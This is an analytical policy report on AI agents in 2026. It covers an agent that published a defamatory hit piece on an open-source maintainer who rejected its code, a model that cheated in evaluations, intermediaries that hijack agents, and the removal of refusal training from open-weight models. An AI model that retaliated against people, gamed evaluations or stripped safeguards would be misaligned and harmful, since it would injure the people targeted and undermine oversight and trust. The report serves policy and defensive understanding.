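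In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change that might make the library faster. The task was labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh recognised the submission as the work of an AI agent and closed it.

The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and linked to it from the discussion. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent had researched Shambaugh for the article but got some of the facts wrong. It later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

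Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the incident because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh.

Shambaugh tried to work out whether a person had written the attack. The activity log in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows the account working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack appearing about eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, since an operator could have messaged the agent at any point. Willison similarly observed that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but that it would also be trivial to prompt one to do it.

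The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about the work, and after that mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

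The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". They never explained why they left it running for another six days.

They also shared the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to not back down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to "be an asshole" or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate prompting that people often use to get around a model's refusal training.

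The operator may not have written the whole file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like model output. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and might have picked up ideas there.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates seem reasonable, but some of the evidence is less independent than it looks. For example, Shambaugh notes that the SOUL.md shared by the operator matched the one on the agent's blog, but the operator controlled both. No outsider has seen the full logs.

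The operator is the person most responsible under any of these explanations. Even if they didn't order the attack, they gave an agent a public platform, told it to answer critics without asking first, and let it continue after it had attacked someone. Whether they would be legally liable is a separate question. The virtual machine was a sensible precaution, but it protected only the operator's own data and couldn't stop the agent from using its GitHub account and blog against Shambaugh.

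Holding a model developer responsible is harder. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator's account doesn't establish which model wrote the attack. Even a provider that received the whole article might have had little reason to refuse, because people often ask models to write angry blog posts.

GitHub was in a better position to act because it hosted both the account and the blog and could have closed them without knowing who the operator was. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then became inactive. Shambaugh, who already knew how OpenClaw worked and could spend hours that day writing a reply, suspects that the next victims will be less prepared, and wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its owner.

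### Moltbook

Moltbook, where the Rathbun agent had spent some of its time, opened on January 28, 2026. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht designed it as a forum where agents would post and people could only watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing philosophy, forming unions and proposing a secret language.

Many of these posts were weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. At first, the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and a Wired journalist posted there directly. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity, though it is unclear how many of them wrote the posts themselves and how many prompted an agent to. Even a post that nobody requested could be an imitation of the science fiction and social media in a model's training data.

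The security failures were easier to verify. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that gave access to the site's whole database, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents. Only 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of about 88 each, which is another reason not to treat a count of agents as a count of users. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours, and Meta bought the site in March.

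### Governing ClawHub

Steinberger announced on February 14, 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies and state-owned companies. Employers can enforce such a rule on office computers, but not on agents people run at home. Version 2.0, which the foundation released in August, was easier to install, but its sandbox was still off by default.

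The project had more control over ClawHub. By May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. That requirement was a small obstacle to someone who planned ahead. Three automated scanners checked each skill, and the registry showed users the results. It hid a skill once more than three people had reported it, and moderators could then restore it, delete it or ban its author.

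Xiong and Zhang tested how well this sort of oversight could work. They compared records of ClawHub from March, June and July 2026, and found that it grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in the 91 days to late June. User reports depend on people examining the skills, and 77.86% of the skills in June had neither a star nor a comment. Of the readable skills, 85% contained text suggesting that they used sensitive abilities, most often running commands or connecting to the internet. The 85% figure came from simple pattern matching, and a web address could be enough for a match, so it shows what skills might do rather than how many are dangerous.

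Popularity wasn't a reliable guide either. Nearly all the older skills were still on the registry in July, but those with more downloads were less likely to be. Xiong and Zhang warn against using stars or downloads in a safety score.

Of the three scanners, one uses a language model, one checks the files for suspicious patterns without running them, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines results from many security companies. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702.

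To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, they decided that 69 deserved a closer look by a person, which is a much lower bar than calling them malicious.

| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Acceptable skills that it flagged anyway | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with |
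|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Pattern checks | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The best scanner missed about two in five of the skills that needed review. Even with all three scanners combined, about 24% of the skills that none of them flagged still needed review. These rates may not hold for the whole registry, because the audit could sample only from the 276 skills whose files exactly matched a copy from March. Skills that nobody had updated since then may differ from the rest.

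At ten minutes each, reviewing the 24,148 skills flagged by scanners would take one person about two years of full-time work, and would still miss harmful skills that the scanners didn't flag. A project that relies on volunteers would struggle to do this, even though people were adding far fewer new skills by May than in March. It could more easily limit what an installed skill can do by turning on the sandbox and requiring approval for commands. That would make OpenClaw less convenient, which is presumably why the maintainers haven't done it.

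Outsiders can help with the checking only if they can see the registry's records, and some of those became unavailable during the study. The public archive of skill files went offline after March. ClawHub also stopped showing the text of users' comments, so people browsing the registry can no longer read any warnings that earlier users left.

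## April to November 2026: developers change the terms for outside agents

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed their terms for outside agents. Anthropic could not turn on the sandbox in a copy of OpenClaw running on someone's laptop, but many of those copies used Claude, and Anthropic could set Claude's price and decide who could buy it. In June, the US government also helped choose some of OpenAI's customers.

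### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

Anthropic's subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use Claude up to a limit, while its API customers pay for all the text the model reads and writes. People running OpenClaw had good reason to prefer the flat fee, because by default an OpenClaw agent checked for work every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, even if its operator never sent it a message.

By November 2025 Anthropic had barred outside developers from offering subscription usage limits through their products without approval. In April 2026 it also restricted how subscribers could use their own plans. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email telling subscribers that from April 4 their plans would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". They could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid separately, and Anthropic offered them a one-time credit worth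 a month's subscription.

The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs would rise as much as 50-fold. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* reported that its author, who admitted to being a demanding user, faced a bill of $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, for an agent that wrote code, reviewed documents and reorganised files. In its email, Anthropic blamed limited capacity and said it was putting its core products first. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

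The change made unsupervised agents more expensive but no safer, because an operator who paid got the same model and could give it the same permissions.

Anthropic then planned a wider limit. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that Anthropic would split subscription usage into two pools on June 15. One pool would cover Anthropic's own interfaces, such as its chat app and Claude Code when a person used it directly. The other would cover agents running through the Agent SDK, through outside tools such as Zed, or through `claude -p`, a command that lets a script run Claude Code without a person typing. The second pool would have a fixed monthly credit of $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two levels of Max. Once the credit ran out, users would pay API prices. At the Forrester author's rate, the $200 credit would last four to eight days.

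The April rule depended on whose scaffold the subscriber used. The June plan would also have limited Anthropic's own software when a script was running it. That is closer to the distinction that matters for safety, because a script can keep an agent running all night.

Anthropic paused the plan on the day it was due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that the SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. The notice doesn't mention OpenClaw or the April email, so OpenClaw users may not have known which rule applied to them.

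An update on October 7 added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. Agent SDK use still counts toward the plan's limits when a subscriber signs in with the plan, but draws on the credits when they connect with an API key from a linked account. The credits also cover Anthropic's hosted platform and the Claude API, so they should work for an OpenClaw agent that uses such a key.

Anthropic is stricter with people who build products for others. According to its *Legal and compliance*, these developers should use API keys or a supported cloud service, and may not put a Claude login in their own app or send their users' requests through a subscription. A company can host Claude Code for its customers if it leaves the program unmodified and each customer signs in with their own account and pays for their own use. The host can't buy usage and resell it unless Anthropic agrees.

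These are mostly billing rules, but they also help with safety. When every customer has a separate account, Anthropic or its cloud partner can suspend one customer without cutting off the rest.

### The government chooses customers for GPT-5.6

In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information, quotes a memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" and that he hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

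The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies.

OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request as mandatory, even though a recent executive order called for a voluntary review of new models, especially their effects on cybersecurity. The government had just forced Anthropic to take Fable, a newly released public model, offline, although officials had reportedly raised no objections when Anthropic announced its plans.

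The Decoder describes fears that this amounts to an informal licensing system. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might eventually license the release of frontier models. In this case officials chose the individual buyers, and so chose who could build agents on the model first. A phone call from the commerce secretary lacks the written criteria and appeal process that a licensing law would normally include.

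Altman told the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". A decent argument for doing it briefly is that a model good at finding software flaws is safer if defenders get it first. But approving a customer doesn't control what agents the customer builds or how much supervision those agents get.

### OpenAI's rule for intermediaries

A few months later OpenAI introduced its own approval requirement. Many builders reach its models through a model-access intermediary, such as a model router or AI gateway, which passes on their requests. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require "prior review and approval" for services that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly. An application doesn't need approval simply because it uses an OpenAI model for its own features. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements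 still apply, so an intermediary whose contract already permits resale may be in a stronger position.

The policy doesn't list what an approved intermediary must do. OpenAI set that out separately in its announcement on October 21. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an intermediary has to:

- apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards
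- examine suspected misuse and deal with any problems it finds
- align enforcement across services.

The Chinese technology site Huxiu interprets the last duty as a shared ban, under which a user banned by one intermediary can't move to another. Its commentary *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) compares the policy to an emperor recruiting outlaws instead of fighting them.

Huxiu also explains OpenAI's reasoning. A router can't remove the safeguards built into a model, but it can weaken monitoring and investigations of the model's use by sending thousands of users' requests through one account. OpenAI could single out one of those users only if the router supplied accurate safety identifiers.

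OpenAI also reviewed applications individually and required builders to register them until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and far more developers use OpenAI's API now, so reviewing every application again would be a huge job. There are far fewer intermediaries to review, and each is responsible for many users.

### A router, a scheduling app and a hosted OpenClaw

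Suppose the agent that sorts an inbox gets its model through a router. On each turn, the scaffold sends the history to the router, which uses its own key to forward it to OpenAI and then returns the reply. The router sells direct access to models, so it needs approval. If the agent starts writing scam emails, OpenAI might notice the pattern, but the router knows which customer's account the emails came from. The router would have to investigate and, if necessary, cut off that customer.

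A scheduling app that uses an OpenAI model to compare calendars and suggest lunch times doesn't need approval on that ground, because its customers use the features its builder designed. It would need approval if the builder gave customers keys to call the model from their own software. The rest of OpenAI's policy still applies, including a ban on automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, which could matter if a clinic used the app to cancel patients' appointments.

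A company that runs OpenClaw on its servers for other people is harder to classify. If each customer supplies their own OpenAI key, OpenAI already has an account for each of them, so there is little reason to require approval. If the company instead uses one key for all customers and includes the model in a monthly fee, it could argue that it sells an application and that the model only powers the application's features. But OpenClaw will attempt almost anything a customer texts it, so the customer gets much of what a router provides.

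OpenAI's policy doesn't define "direct access" precisely enough to settle this, so a sensible host would ask OpenAI before launching. A host that also let customers connect other programs to the model would clearly need approval.

A hosted OpenClaw agent with someone's email and bank details could also do much more damage than a router that only passes text along. The approval rule doesn't account for this difference because it depends on who gets access to the model, not on what the agent can do.

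### Safety, revenue and copying

There is good evidence that some intermediaries are dangerous. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study described by Huxiu, tested 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 tried to steal cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Agents are especially vulnerable because a scaffold carries out the tool requests it receives. An intermediary that alters a model's reply can therefore take control of an agent whose operator has switched approvals off.

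Another study, *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared unofficial services with the official APIs. It found performance gaps of up to 47.21%. The unofficial services' models failed 45.83% of the tests meant to confirm their identity, so some customers may have paid for one model and received another.

These findings are a strong reason to vet intermediaries, but someone who steals cryptocurrency from customers is unlikely to apply for approval. OpenAI would have to find and close that seller's accounts, which it could already do before the new policy. The approval rule is more useful for legitimate routers because they have a business to lose.

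OpenAI also has money at stake. Huxiu reports that some resellers draw on pools of accounts that are mostly stolen, leaked or bought at a discount, and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. The rule threatens services such as b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May. It had more than two million users by early July and offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment. A service that doesn't know who its customers are would struggle to investigate them, so requiring b.ai to change could help both safety and OpenAI's revenue.

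OpenAI also wants to stop rivals from training models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. On September 30 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Three weeks later it announced the intermediary rule, along with clearer restrictions on using its models to train substitutes for them. The restrictions cover scores, rankings and corrections as well as outputs used as training data. Routers handle outputs in bulk, and Huxiu speculates that OpenAI wants approved routers to watch for copying.

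OpenAI defends the training restrictions on safety grounds, citing the real risk that a copied model gains capabilities without gaining the safeguards. But the ban covers any model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's, including a rival's model with excellent safeguards. OpenAI could have limited the ban to models without adequate protections, so the broader wording strongly suggests that it also wants to protect its business.

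### The gatekeeping dispute

Critics worry about giving model developers this much power over their competitors. Anthropic sells its own agents, and the April change made a competing scaffold more expensive to use with a Claude subscription. OpenAI now decides which routers can offer its models alongside its rivals', although those routers could help its customers leave by making it easy to switch models.

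Huxiu argues that approved routers will depend on OpenAI for their prices, customer information and risk rules. Approval may also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A company the size of OpenRouter, the best-known router, can afford a compliance department, but a gateway run by two people probably can't. OpenRouter offers over 300 models. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it would buy OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

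Anthropic also excludes some customers because of who owns them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports on a policy update that took effect on November 12. Under the update, Anthropic's ban on use in unsupported regions also applies to businesses that people or organisations from those regions control or mostly own. A builder in London could lose access to Claude because of its shareholders, however safe its agents are. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

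OpenAI replies that it wants the same safeguards wherever people use its models. Its *Safety* news page lists the October announcement as "Broad access through consistent standards". According to Huxiu, OpenAI promises in the announcement to make consistent and proportionate decisions based on documented behaviour and risks. OpenAI also says it will reconsider a restriction if the intermediary's behaviour or safeguards improve enough. It hasn't explained in detail how it will make these decisions.

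This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI wants to shut down intermediaries, and the exemption for ordinary applications helps. But OpenAI still writes the standards, judges the applicants and hears the appeals. Critics would have less to worry about if someone outside the company could review its refusals.

### Which agents the terms can reach

Builders can use a developer's tool without its model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers save money by running Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Claude Code can still ask for permission before it acts, because that check is part of the scaffold. But Claude's refusal training no longer applies, and Anthropic can't monitor model calls sent to other companies.

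Anthropic may free up capacity by raising the price of running agents on Claude, but a higher price also gives builders a reason to switch to models whose safeguards may be weaker.

Developers' terms affect the five ways of obtaining an agent very differently:

| Route | What the model developer's terms can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's finished product | Price, features and who can have an account | Very little |
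| Hosted agent platform | The platform's access to the model, and the conditions for passing that access on | Tools and permissions, unless the developer also runs the platform |
| API with own scaffold | Price, who can have an account and which intermediaries can sell access | The scaffold, tools and permissions |
| Open weights at an inference provider | Little, unless the provider also sells the developer's closed models | The provider's prices and its checks on customers |
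| Open weights on own machine | Nothing beyond the terms of the model's licence, which are hard to enforce | Everything about how the agent runs |

The terms have the most effect on agents that use closed models, and even there they mostly determine who gets access and at what price. They could affect some open-weight agents indirectly. For example, a router that sells both kinds of model might close a customer's whole account for misusing GPT.

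That customer could still go to an inference provider that has no dealings with OpenAI. Users who have done nothing wrong may also leave. Huxiu expects that if OpenAI drives an intermediary out of business, the intermediary's customers will change models instead of paying OpenAI's full price. Switching would be easy, because the same services already sell Claude, Gemini and Chinese models.

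## 2025 to 2026: agents on open weights, with no provider involved

An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has no account that anyone can close, unlike a customer who leaves OpenAI for an open-weight model hosted by an inference provider.

Suppose the agent that sorts an inbox runs entirely on a desktop computer. The scaffold sends the history to a model on the same machine, so no outside company receives the subject lines or the requests to move mail. If the operator keeps no logs, there are none. The model's developer has no account to suspend and can't recall the file or force an update. If researchers discover that this version is especially vulnerable to prompt injection, the developer can publish a better one, but the old one will keep working until the operator replaces it.

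The mail company can still lock an account that sends ten thousand scams, even if it doesn't know whether a person or an agent is sending them. GitHub was in a similar position with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Outsiders can respond to what a fully local agent does on their services, though usually only after the damage has started.

Victims also lose the warning a provider could give them. Anthropic could warn the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers' traffic passed through its servers. If the same group had used a local model, the first warning would have had to come from the victims' own security staff.

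### How much memory a model needs

The main obstacle to running the best open models at home is memory. A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory to run it at a useful speed, and the space they take up is easy to calculate:

```
memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
```

At 16 bits, a common format, each parameter takes two bytes. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter cuts the memory to a quarter but usually makes the model slightly worse. The table includes two real models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3 Flash, and the investor Tunguz gives that of Kimi K3. The last column assumes chips with 80 GB of memory each, like the larger version of Nvidia's A100.

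| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 640 GB | 160 GB | 2, with no room to spare |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures cover only the weights. The model also stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model might have 48 layers and store 1,024 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. That comes to about 98,000 bytes per token (48 × 1,024 × 2), so a history of 100,000 tokens needs almost 10 GB. With the weights, the total is about 25 GB, slightly too much for a 24 GB graphics card.

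This is a particular problem for agents because their history grows with every turn. An agent can start a job with enough memory and run out halfway through, unless the scaffold compresses the history. Compression can also drop important instructions, as when Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction to ask before deleting her email.

A good gaming computer can run a small model, but the strongest open models need a server. Most people who want to build an agent on one of the strongest models will have to use an inference provider or rent chips in a data centre. There doesn't seem to be a good count of how many open-weight agents run on each of these.

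An inference provider can read the text and cut off the customer, which is why some proposals would give these companies duties of their own. A company that only rents out chips can end the rental, but it doesn't normally see what the customer's model is writing.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually compare open and closed models by asking how long ago a closed model was equally good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

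The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so the gap at release didn't steadily shrink or grow across these three models. Raschka could only compare public models, and the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

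The gap appears to be larger in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October 2026. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse of the pattern in the other two analyses when it tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The model's hacking ability resembled that of a closed model released four months earlier, while its overall ability resembled that of one released six months earlier.

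The choice of tests probably explains much of this. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which is harder to do with a private test. The three-month estimate may therefore understate how far open models lag in ordinary use.

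The gap may also depend on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated network. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. Even so, the overall gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

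A fully local agent on a home computer is further behind, because the best open models won't fit in its memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match or sometimes beat the best models of a year earlier. If that still holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run something roughly as good as the best model of December 2025, which suggests that the protection offered by memory limits is temporary. The spies who used Claude for most of their tactical work did so in September 2025, but this doesn't mean that anyone with a gaming computer could repeat their campaign. They also needed a framework that took skilled people a lot of work to build, and a small model's benchmark scores may overstate its ability on long jobs.

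### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this seemed to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

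*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks, which is the only one of the three that is part of the weights.

Anthropic tested the model after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders. Those defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the scores:

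| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, so GLM-5.3 had gained an ability that its predecessor didn't show.

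A 12% success rate is also more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.878¹⁰). They aren't really independent, since some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, but an attacker loses little by failing. In one session, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

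Other evaluations put GLM-5.3 further behind. On the Chrome test, Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. On the same test, CAISI reported 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best American result. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher than Anthropic's 12% because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models in hacking, but also called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

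Fasano and colleagues then tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, and simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on, though the comparison is a little unfair because two of the three techniques need access that Claude's API doesn't provide. The third works without the weights and succeeded against GLM-5.3 64% of the time, so part of the problem was that model's own training. The rest would affect any open-weight model.

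People who have a model's weights can also permanently train away its refusals. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 hours of chip time, which cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and was no worse at answering science questions. Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200.

Most attackers wouldn't have to pay even that, since altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release. They would still have to pay to run a copy. Anthropic's figures imply a price of $2 per chip-hour, so the seven chips needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost $14 an hour, or about $10,000 a month. A criminal group that demands ransoms of $75,000 or more could afford that, though a teenager probably couldn't.

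Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention the two-week delay. That description is somewhat harsh, but CAISI's assessment and later experiments by Epoch AI support the main claim about the model's hacking ability.

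Those experiments concerned the delay between a software company publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to build working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes. It succeeded against six releases, for about $1,000 each. The best response here is for browser makers to shorten the delay, which doesn't require control of the model and would protect users from attackers using any model or none.

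GLM-5.3 may also cause trouble for people who mean no harm. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it violated instructions in some evaluations. An operator who runs such a model locally has to notice such violations without a provider's help.

It is harder to say whether criminals have made much use of GLM-5.3. On October 6, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The absence of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But an attacker running a model locally leaves no record with a provider, so investigators might find the break-in and never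 learn which model was used.

### Shankar's 100 agents

In September 2026, *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) described a programmer's test of what such agents could do to an ordinary person. He had about 100 agents attack his own online accounts for five hours, using three open-weight models whose refusals other people had already removed. The models ran on rented cloud chips with OpenAI's Codex as the scaffold, so OpenAI supplied part of a hacking agent but received none of its traffic.

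The agents got into five accounts. In three cases they exploited flaws in old side projects and demonstrations that Shankar had built, and in the other two they worked out passwords. They also made 16 attempts at social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). They claimed to have found six software flaws in total, but Shankar judged three of these harmless or unconvincing.

They failed to reach anything he considered critical, including his main email account, password manager and bank. They also found no previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Even without refusals, the models tended to be more cautious than he had asked them to be.

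This was an informal experiment with one unusual target, since most people don't have a decade of half-forgotten programs online. Shankar didn't compare the agents with a human hacker or with simpler automated tools, so it is hard to tell how much the models added. But he gave the agents little more than his name, and he thought that better instructions and coordination would improve the results substantially.

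How thoroughly the agents investigated him probably matters more than the number of accounts. Within a few hours they had searched his public history and tested nearly every project he had put online. A skilled human attacker would rarely put that much effort into targeting someone who isn't rich or famous. If agents make this work easy, people who were safe because attackers wouldn't bother with them will need better passwords.

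The experiment wasn't fully local, either. The company renting out the chips could have stopped the models by closing Shankar's account if it had known what they were doing.

### Safeguards meant to survive a download

Because people can remove refusals so easily, some researchers have tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. People would then have to teach the model the missing ability, not just remove the refusals that block it.

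Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge that developers want their models to have. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times more than models with earlier kinds of protection. However, it could still use the missing information when someone put it in the input. This weakness is especially serious for agents, because an agent with a search tool can find the information and add it to its own input.

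Filtering is also hard for outsiders to check. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with full details of its training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. When the training data isn't released, outsiders have to test the finished model and trust the developer's account of what was removed.

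Other researchers work on tamper resistance, which means training a model so that its safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two of these methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could defeat protections that had looked durable. Showing that a safeguard will last is difficult because other people can keep attacking it for years after researchers have finished their limited set of tests.

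Tamper resistance could still make safeguards more expensive to remove. If a new method made removing GLM-5.3's refusals 100 times more expensive, Anthropic's $4,400 figure would become $440,000. Very few hobbyists would pay that, but a government or a large criminal group could, and only one of them would have to pay it and post the result. Tamper resistance would help most if it delayed the first altered copy long enough for defenders to prepare, or if the sites that host models took such copies down quickly.

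### The case for open weights

Much of what makes local agents hard to supervise also makes them useful. The inbox agent on the desktop computer keeps the owner's mail private, which matters even more for a clinic or a law firm. Its model also won't change unexpectedly, so a team that depends on an old version can keep using it indefinitely.

Independence matters most to people large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers without a phone signal can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone.

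Open models also put downward pressure on prices. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed less of it. Low prices help attackers as well as legitimate customers, who are the majority.

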